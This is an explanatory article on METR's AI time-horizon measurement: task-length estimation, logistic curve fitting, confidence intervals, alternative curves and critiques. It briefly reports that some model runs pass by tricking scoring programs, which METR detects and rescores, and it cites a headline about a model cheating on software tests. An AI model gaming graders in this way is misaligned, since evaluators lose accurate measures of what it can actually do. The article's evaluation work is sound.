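Contractors sorted the fixes in SWE-bench Verified into four groups by length: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. To calculate a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues needed one length for each group, so they took the geometric mean of its lower and upper limits. This gives 30 minutes for the second group and 2 hours for the third. The fourth group has no upper limit, so they set one at 16 hours, which gives 8 hours. For the first group, they used a lower limit of 1 minute, which gives 3.9 minutes.

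METR's own baseliners averaged 32.9 minutes on the four fixes they tried from this group, more than eight times the assumed length. Part of the gap comes from choosing 1 minute as the lower end, but their average would still be more than twice the assumed length if every fix in the group were counted as 15 minutes long.

The harder fixes took about as long as the annotators expected, so the estimated lengths are much too short only for the easy ones. This lowers the horizons of weaker models most, because those horizons depend on the easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's main suite but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. For the more capable o1, the figures are 39 and 51 minutes. Because the early models start so low, progress looks faster on SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with about every 143 days for the 2024 models on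 METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotations may account for the difference. They had too few timed fixes, only six, to correct the lengths. Still, an error that varies with task length can distort a growth rate even when the same annotators rated every task.

### First-solve times in hacking contests

In cybersecurity, testers can take human times from capture-the-flag contests instead of hiring people to attempt the tasks. Teams in these contests attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Organisers often record when the first team submits each flag, known as the "first blood" time. These records cover some very hard problems.

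A first-solve time, however, is the time of the fastest team in the contest, while METR's lengths describe how long a typical successful person takes. If times varied as much as they did among METR's baseliners, the fastest of 10 equally skilled competitors would usually need about a third of the typical time, and the fastest of 100 about a seventh. The winners of international contests are also far more skilled than most professionals.

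Teamwork makes the times even harder to interpret. One contest problem, which involved tricking a key-storage service into granting administrator access, has a recorded time of about 7.5 hours for the first team to solve it. The record doesn't show how many people worked on the problem or when they started. If four people worked on it throughout, it took 30 hours of labour. If the clock started with the contest and the team spent the first 6 hours on other problems, it took only 1.5 hours of the team's time.

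*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a self-funded 2025 study by Peters, a software engineer, uses human completion times to apply METR's method to five sets of tasks. He found that the best models had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, doubling about every five months. He compared this with a horizon of about an hour for software tasks. The gap is even larger for o3, which he and METR both tested.

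Only 40 of Peters's 552 tasks, those from a benchmark called CyBench, had first-solve times, which range from 2 minutes to 25 hours. For 150 tasks from two easier sets of contest problems, he estimated the lengths with the help of Claude Opus 4, using CyBench times as reference points. The remaining 362 tasks are command-line exercises that take at most 4 minutes. He timed himself on some and estimated the rest, partly with AI help. He writes that he relied more on the AI model as the tasks got longer and more complex, because he isn't a security professional.

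Peters suspects that the speed of the elite teams explains a large part of the gap between his horizons and METR's. When a commenter pointed out that a first-solve time is the fastest of a group, Peters agreed that this could have lowered his horizons significantly. Using the fastest of 100 competitors would by itself make tasks look about seven times too short, which is consistent with his suspicion. But a horizon of 6 minutes depends mainly on tasks of around that length, and most of those have estimated lengths rather than first-solve times. Peters and the AI model used the contest results only as reference points for those estimates, so it is unclear how much of the bias carried over.

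Other parts of the study could also have lowered the result. Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools only 15 or 25 times, depending on the set. Hacking may also be harder for models than programming, as Peters suggests, because a single wrong step can ruin an attack without showing what went wrong. But many of the problems were probably in the models' training data, which would have raised their scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI was ten times worse at hacking than at programming in 2025. The growth rate is more trustworthy if all the lengths are wrong by about the same factor, but that is uncertain when different sets of tasks got their lengths in different ways.

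In November 2025, Peters announced an extension of the study led by Jack Payne. They planned to pay a security expert to estimate the task lengths and to reconcile the estimates with first-solve times where these exist. An expert should judge long attacks better than a software engineer with an AI assistant. But if the expert is no more accurate than METR's estimators, one in five of the new lengths will be wrong by more than a factor of four.

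## Fitting the curve and reading off a time horizon

To predict a model's chance of success from the length of a task, Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task length, and METR estimates *h* and β for each model. The 50% time horizon is *h*, and the *slope*, β, measures how fast the model's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when *x* is zero, nearly 100% when *x* is large and positive, and nearly 0% when *x* is large and negative.

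If a task is as long as the horizon, log *h* − log *t* is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. For models with the same slope, this chance depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length. A model with a one-hour horizon has the same chance on a half-hour task as a model with a ten-hour horizon has on a five-hour task.

If the logarithms are base 2, log *h* − log *t* is the number of doublings between the task length *t* and the horizon *h*. A slope of 0.6 per doubling then means the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a factor of e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 each time the task length doubles.

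Take a model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2) ≈ 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives σ(−1.2) ≈ 23%. The whole curve looks like this:

| Task length | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 6.0 to 1 | 86% |
| 30 min | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
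| 1 h | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 2 h | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 h | 1 to 1.8 | 35% |
| 8 h | 1 to 3.3 | 23% |
| 16 h | 1 to 6.0 | 14% |

Since the curve falls gradually, a model can complete some tasks that are longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes but completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly describes the horizon in its introduction as the length of the longest task a model can complete, but explains the method correctly further down.

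### From runs to a fitted curve

METR first scores every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. Others produce a score between 0 and 1, and METR sets a pass mark for each, so a run that falls just short counts the same as one that achieves nothing. On HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score the baseliners were trying to reach.

Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the partial scores, which raised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about one hour to nearly two. They thought partial scores made better use of the eight-hour research tasks, on which models often make some progress without reaching the pass mark. But they thought partial scores overstated the horizons of recent models, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person on half of the attempts.

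In some runs, the model passes without doing the task by tricking the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for these runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and correct their scores. METR now makes six runs per task, down from about eight in the original study.

METR next weights the tasks, because its suite contains families of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make one crossword can probably make another, so ten crosswords provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. METR gives each task a weight of 1 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4. In the original suite, the 66 tasks that take people under a minute belong to only five families, so together they count for no more than about 18 unrelated tasks.

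METR then looks for the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. For any pair of values, the formula predicts a chance of success *p* on each task. METR (2026) compares the predictions with the results by calculating the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = sum over all tasks of *w* × [*S* × ln *p* + (1 − *S*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

*S* is the share of runs in which the model passed the task, *w* is the task's weight, and ln is the natural logarithm. The total is always negative or zero, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

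For the example model, the predicted chance of success on a 30-minute task is 77%. If every run passes, the task contributes ln 0.77 ≈ −0.26 to the total before weighting. If every run fails, it contributes ln 0.23 ≈ −1.5. On a one-minute task, the predicted chance is 98.4%, and the task contributes about −4.2 if every run fails. Because confident predictions that turn out wrong reduce the total so much, failures on a few very easy tasks may make the fitted curve flatter. This is one reason METR has tried other curves.

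METR runs the search separately for each model, so adding a new one doesn't change the older models' horizons unless METR also changes the tasks.

### Reading off other success rates

The horizon at success rate *p* is shorter than the 50% horizon by this number of doublings (longer, if *p* is under 50%):

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. The example model's 80% horizon is therefore 120 ÷ 2^2.3 ≈ 24 minutes.

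Two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons. The example model's 80% horizon would be 11 minutes with a slope of 0.4 and 41 minutes with a slope of 0.9. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 per doubling.

METR publishes an equivalent formula, which is easy to misuse:

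horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

This version uses natural logarithms, so its slope is not per doubling. Dividing a slope per doubling by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it. The example model's slope of 0.6 becomes 0.87, and the formula again gives 24 minutes. Using 0.6 without converting it would give 12 minutes. METR uses both conventions. The slopes in its study of other domains are per doubling, since the study describes a slope of 0.25 as a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, and e^0.25 ≈ 1.28.

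The same calculation gives the example model a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, on which it is hard to time people accurately. Faulty tasks are another problem, because if one task in a hundred were impossible to pass due to a mistake in its scoring program, even a perfect model would succeed only 99% of the time.

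### The interval around a horizon

A different suite of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different horizon. METR estimates this variation with a *bootstrap*, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one.

To calculate a 95% interval for a time horizon, METR draws task families at random from its suite until it has as many as the suite contains. It can draw the same family more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family in the same way, and runs within each task, before recalculating the weights and fitting a new curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

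These intervals are wide. METR's original suite gave GPT-5 a horizon of 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from a larger suite of 228 tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. (All the January figures predate METR's correction of a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.)

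Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Running GPT-5 a hundred times on each task would remove the luck of individual runs, but the estimate would still depend on which tasks the suite contains. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty, especially tasks around and above the model's horizon. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

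The bootstrap resamples only METR's existing tasks, so it doesn't account for a change in the kind of task. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old suite, with an interval from 4.0 to 16.1. On the new suite its horizon was 3.6 minutes, just outside that interval, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The interval is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on another organisation's tasks.

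Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence that one model is more capable. In the January results, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes with an interval from 74 to 201, which overlaps with GPT-5's. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an easier suite would have raised both horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of different models are highly correlated for this reason, and they were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. A better comparison would use the same tasks for both models in each bootstrap sample and calculate the ratio of their horizons. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't measure the uncertainty in that ratio.

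As Witkin pointed out, the intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including it makes the intervals 14% wider, a small change given that they already span a factor of four. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would matter much more, changing every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

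METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task suite, which has few tasks long enough to show where models with horizons that long start to fail. In November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

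### Human time in place of learned difficulty

METR adapted its formula from *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods that exam designers use to estimate how able each person is and how hard each question is. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

σ(β(ability − difficulty))

The designers estimate people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using only a record of who answered which questions correctly. A question counts as hard if even able people tend to get it wrong. In this version, each question also has its own slope, which measures how sharply it separates stronger from weaker people.

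METR uses the logarithm of human completion time as a task's difficulty, so a model's ability is log *h*, which METR can convert into minutes or hours. Item response theory would instead estimate difficulty from the models' results. This would give an abstract ability score that still had to be translated into human time, and each model's score would depend on which other models were tested.

METR also fits a slope for each model rather than for each task. It has far more tasks than models, so this leaves fewer numbers to estimate. The drawback is that the formula predicts a given model will have the same chance of success on all tasks of the same length, although some are much harder for AI than others.

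Kwa and colleagues altered a task in a way that made it harder for people but easier for o1. The task involves finding a fact in a collection of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", the name in the instructions, and found nothing because the document was called "ARA report". Without that name, it searched more broadly and found the document more often.

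Such cases matter less if they average out over many tasks, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that averaging doesn't remove. He used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Difficulty barely increases with length for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside this range, it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted results better on data he had left out of the fit. The hours still have meaning, but equal ratios between horizons needn't reflect equal gains in ability.

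### Estimating a horizon from an overall score

METR's method needs the result of every run, but developers often publish only the share of tasks their model solved. That share contains much of the information about the horizon, because METR's fit makes the average predicted chance of success equal the model's weighted score. The score therefore determines *h* if we know the task lengths and the slope.

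A comment under the forum post *how to game the metr plot* suggests an even simpler method for tasks whose lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. With the tasks sorted from shortest to longest, a model that scores 60% has a horizon equal to the length of the task 60% of the way up the list. If the tasks run from 1 minute to about 17 hours, which is ten doublings, that horizon is about six doublings above 1 minute, or 64 minutes. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 69 minutes. The two methods differ more near the top of the range, where a score of 90% gives 8.5 hours from the list and about 21 hours from the curve, which is longer than any task in the set.

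METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* describes a more general method for tests that METR did not run itself. It assumes a slope of about 0.6 per doubling, the average on METR's own suite. It also allows for guessing. If *c* is the chance of getting a question right by guessing, the predicted chance of success becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

METR sets *c* to 0 for open questions, 1/4 for multiple-choice questions with four options, and 1/1000 for a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

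METR then averages these predictions over all the questions and looks for the *h* at which the average equals the published score. A larger *h* raises the predicted average, so a computer can find the right value by trial and error.

Lucky guesses can make a model's time horizon look much longer than it is. Suppose that every question on a test takes a person 10 minutes and has four options, and that a model scores 62.5%. After allowing for guessing, the chance that the model really solves a question is (62.5% − 25%) ÷ 75% = 50%, so its horizon is 10 minutes. Without the correction, the horizon would appear to be 18 minutes.

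Separate scores for easy and hard questions are much more useful than one overall score because they also give the slope. Suppose a model solves 80% of a developer's 15-minute tasks and 40% of its 2-hour tasks. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 2:3, a factor of 6, over three doublings of task length. The slope is therefore ln 6 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6 in log-odds per doubling, and the 50% horizon is about 75 minutes.

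METR tested the shortcut on its own suite, where it could also calculate horizons from the individual runs. The two results always differed by less than a factor of two and usually by less than 25%. METR attributes most of the difference to the weighting of families, which the shortcut ignores. The test was favourable to the shortcut, however, because the slope it assumes came from the same suite.

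The error can be much larger when the slope is wrong and the score is far from 50%. A model that solves 95% of a set of 15-minute tasks has a horizon of 7.5 hours if its slope is 0.6, but only 2.4 hours if its slope is 0.9. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high score.

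The method can now settle the opening puzzle of Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers whose models solved 62% and 41% of their own hacking tasks. Suppose that one group of security specialists times both sets, and that each of Alder's tasks takes them 15 minutes and each of Birch's 3 hours. If all tasks in a set are equally long and guessing doesn't help, no trial and error is necessary. For a score *s*, the horizon is

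*h* = *t* × 2^(ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ β)

With a slope of 0.6, this gives:

- Alder: 15 × 2^(0.49 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 26 minutes
- Birch: 180 × 2^(−0.36 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 118 minutes, or about 2 hours

Birch's model has the lower score, but its horizon is more than four times as long. The equal task lengths are a simplification, but they make little difference here. If half of Birch's tasks took 1 hour and the other half took 9 hours, the model's horizon would still be about 107 minutes.

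The order of the two models doesn't depend much on the assumed slope either, because both scores are fairly close to 50%. Birch's model has the longer horizon as long as both slopes are above 0.25, even if they differ. At a slope of 0.25, Alder's model would have a horizon of 58 minutes and Birch's 66 minutes. METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a meaningful time horizon when most models have slopes below 0.25 on a test.

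## Checking the assumptions behind the time horizon

METR's published 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours and 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates that interval by resampling its tasks and runs. This resampling keeps the method's assumptions fixed, including that the success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve with a separate slope for each model, that the task lengths are exact, and that only length makes a task hard.

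In its March 2026 analysis, METR tested several of these assumptions, mostly on Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time. A strong model solves many of the longest tasks, which leaves few failures for estimating where its success rate drops, so the result depends more on the assumptions.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
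| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all AI models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve instead of logistic | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Some of these figures are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports, so they may be off by a few minutes. Every alternative gives a shorter 50% horizon than the standard fit, but all of these horizons lie within METR's interval.

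### Tasks of the same length

METR's formula gives a model the same chance of success on every task of a given length. GPT-5's results don't fit this. Among tasks with lengths near its time horizon, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

Human completion time accounts for most of the variation in the models' average success across tasks in the original suite, but only about half among tasks that take people more than a minute. In both cases, average success drops by 7 to 8 percentage points each time human completion time doubles. Longer tasks are therefore harder for AI models on average, but individual tasks can be much harder or easier than their length implies.

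A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data estimated how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It models each task's difficulty as the average for its length plus a random term. An increase of one standard deviation in the random term raises difficulty as much as multiplying the task's length by 4.7. A two-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore about as hard for a model as an average 9.4-hour task.

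These differences have little effect on 50% horizons, because the unusually hard tasks and the unusually easy ones roughly cancel out. They matter much more for 80% horizons. Suppose that a model solves easy 30-minute tasks 99% of the time, average ones 80% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and that all three kinds are equally common. Its 80% horizon on average tasks is 30 minutes. But its chance of success on a random 30-minute task is about 70%, so its 80% horizon on random tasks is shorter. The reanalysis calls the horizon on average tasks the typical horizon and the horizon on random tasks the marginal horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute, compared with the 15 minutes METR had published.

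He claimed that METR reports roughly the typical horizon, which would make its 80% figures far too optimistic for anyone giving a model a random task. Members of METR's team replied that its method is closer to the marginal horizon, because it fits one curve to easy and hard tasks together, which flattens the curve. He accepted that his description of METR's method was wrong.

That still leaves the gap between 15 minutes and less than one minute. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that METR's figures are shorter because they treat errors in its estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. For example, if METR rates an eight-hour task at two hours, the task will look unusually hard for its length. This explanation is plausible, since most of the longest tasks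 have only estimated lengths. Still, the disagreement shows how much an 80% horizon depends on the statistical model.

The reanalysis also tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time, including one that levels off. All four fitted past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had earlier found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did, but the shape that best fits past data may still forecast poorly.

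### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models occasionally do fail such tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, even though this worsens the fit on longer tasks.

METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The slope steepened from about 0.4 to about 0.65 per doubling.

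The 50% horizon falls because the curve's average prediction has to match the model's score. If a suite's task lengths are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 minute and 17 hours, a model that solves 80% of the tasks has a horizon of 6.4 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 11.2 hours with a slope of 0.4. The flatter curve predicts more failures on the many tasks shorter than the horizon, so the horizon has to move up to keep the average at 80%. For a model that solves only 20% of the tasks, the same flattening lowers the horizon from 2.7 minutes to 1.5.

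METR's own software made the curves too flat until 3 March 2026. It used *regularisation*, a technique that keeps estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Instead of simply looking for the best fit, the program maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

for each model. Subtracting β² penalises steep slopes. METR now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it also exaggerated the progress between them. It had made 80% horizons too short for nearly all models.

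METR also tried several methods to make the curve less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 only to about 11 hours and 15 minutes. Other methods used curves that approach 100% more slowly, gave less weight to confident wrong predictions, or replaced the formula with average results for tasks of similar length. Across all these methods, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

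### One slope or many

To find out which curve predicts best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and predicted the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI models did best on both of METR's measures of error, but most of the other curves did about as well.

The shared slope probably predicts better because a single model's slope is hard to estimate. Opus 4.6 has few failures on long tasks, so a handful of failures on short ones can change its slope a lot. With a shared slope, the other models' results also help determine how quickly Opus 4.6's success rate should fall as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is about 8 hours and 20 minutes. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, but the test measures predictions across the whole suite, and most of the suite's tasks are much shorter than eight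 hours.

Fitting all models with a shared slope makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, about a fifth in METR's case, so the fit can't show whether one model is more reliable than another.

Even with separate slopes, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. One of the original paper's main authors explained in a note for METR that the curve has only two adjustable numbers to describe both its top and its bottom. If a model improves on tasks that it used to solve only 20% of the time, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. He would prefer a more flexible curve that fits the two ends separately, but METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra numbers, and it had added the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

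### Why long tasks fail

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, which is that a model has a constant chance of failing in each unit of human working time that a task requires. A model that has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task then has a 25% chance of completing a four-hour one, because it has to get through two hours twice. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *h*,

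success probability = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

A constant chance of failure per minute of task length would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps, any of which could ruin the whole attempt. It would also make every model's 80% horizon 32% of its 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. In METR's original results, however, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the standard fit makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant chance of failure would predict.

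Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

success probability = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1, the chance of failure is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, each extra hour of task length adds less risk than the one before. An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a *k* of about 0.8 to 0.6.

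The three curves give these predictions for a model with a two-hour horizon:

| Task length | Constant chance of failure | Weibull, *k* = 0.7 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| 30 min | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| 1 h | 71% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| 8 h | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 16 h | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are almost identical up to the horizon and separate only on longer tasks. METR found that they predicted missing task families about equally well. This isn't surprising for the strongest models, since the suite has few tasks much longer than their horizons. But the choice of curve matters for predicting how often a model will succeed at tasks far beyond its horizon. On a 16-hour task, this model's chance of success is almost three times as high under the logistic curve as under the Weibull.

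A *k* below 1 might mean that models can notice and repair their mistakes, so a mistake during a long task doesn't always lead to failure. It could also arise when every task has a constant risk of failure but some tasks are riskier than others. Models often succeed at short tasks of both kinds. On long tasks, they nearly always fail the risky ones and succeed mostly on the safe ones, so average success falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5's results near its horizon suggest that such differences between tasks explain much of the low *k*.

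Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a *k* of about 0.5 before the correction for noise and about 0.65 after it. None of these fits can show directly whether models recover from mistakes, because they use only the length of each task and whether the model passed, not when a failed attempt went wrong.

### Correcting for errors in the task lengths

METR cannot remove the errors from its task lengths, so it tested the effect of adding more. It multiplied the lengths by random factors of a known size and refitted the curve, 200 times at each of several noise levels. On average, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose as the noise increased. METR then extrapolated this trend back to task lengths with no error, which gives a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, 36% less than the standard figure.

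The method relies on extrapolation, and its results vary a lot. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For the most capable models, METR can't rule out any correction from 0% to 60%. The correction does bring the curves closer together. With all tasks included, the logistic, shared-slope and Weibull curves give Opus 4.6 corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

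As a simpler check, METR also counted every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours long. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. So the long horizons can't be mainly due to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. Multiplying the two corrections would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published one. This is a rough estimate, because both corrections change the same task lengths and may overlap. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which might change the doubling time, but he could not test for this.

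### Public tasks and the 14 tasks of 2025

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. About 15% of the 228 tasks in its suite are public, including all five remaining RE-Bench research problems. A developer could train a model on these tasks, although they are published with a request not to.

Leaving out the public tasks moves most models' 50% horizons up or down by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from leaving out RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed one in none of its runs, two in a quarter of them, and one in half. Opus 4.6 passed three of the four in every run and the other in 86% of its runs.

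METR doesn't think Opus 4.6 had seen the answers. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems ask for the best possible score on some measure, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work in general. Even if METR is right and the high scores are genuine, the horizon still depends heavily on how many such problems the suite contains.

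Critics had raised a similar concern about METR's earlier results. The leading models' horizons grew from about one hour to several hours during 2025, but the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the six that took two to four hours. The HCAST paper also describes the topics of its tasks, many of which involve hacking contests or machine learning. A developer that trained a model on similar problems could, even unintentionally, raise the model's horizon without making it better at other work.

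The small number of tasks is a weakness, but one or two tasks can't create the trend. Fourteen tasks over two doublings of length is seven per doubling, so mastering one more task raises a horizon by roughly 10%, ignoring METR's weights. That is small compared with intervals that span a factor of two in each direction. Defenders of METR's graph also pointed out that the trend covers six years and that other sets of tasks also show exponential growth. One METR employee added that many curves other than the logistic produce the same trend.

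These replies don't address training on similar tasks, which could raise a model's score on all 14 at once. Comparing public and private tasks can't rule this out either, because a model trained on similar problems would do well on both. The METR note on the method's limitations acknowledges that developers can train on any automatically graded task, so a test made of such tasks will probably overstate real-world performance unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

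### Real work inside AI companies

Models' results on the research tasks that AI companies give them provide one check on whether METR's tasks are representative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

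If the tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, METR's formula gives the October agents a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes. METR's figure for Opus 4.6, which came out eight months earlier, is more than five times as long. Context may explain some of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff, an outsider would need longer for the same tasks. But METR's contractors spent only about an hour to an hour and a half more than its maintainers on each repository issue, and adding that much time would not close the gap.

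In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's graph is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. He estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's results to current models gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

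Naam compares against an extrapolation, not horizons that METR measured for these models, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. His conclusion about growth also depends on which success rate is used. OpenAI's four figures imply that the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, which supports his conclusion. But they also imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours and 15 minutes, doubling every five months. The two differ because the slope flattened from 0.7 to 0.46 per doubling of task length. Four success rates are too few to measure an 80% horizon well, but they suggest that OpenAI's agents have improved faster at long tasks than at completing short ones reliably.

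### Above 16 hours

METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none is longer than 30 hours, according to METR's analysis. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

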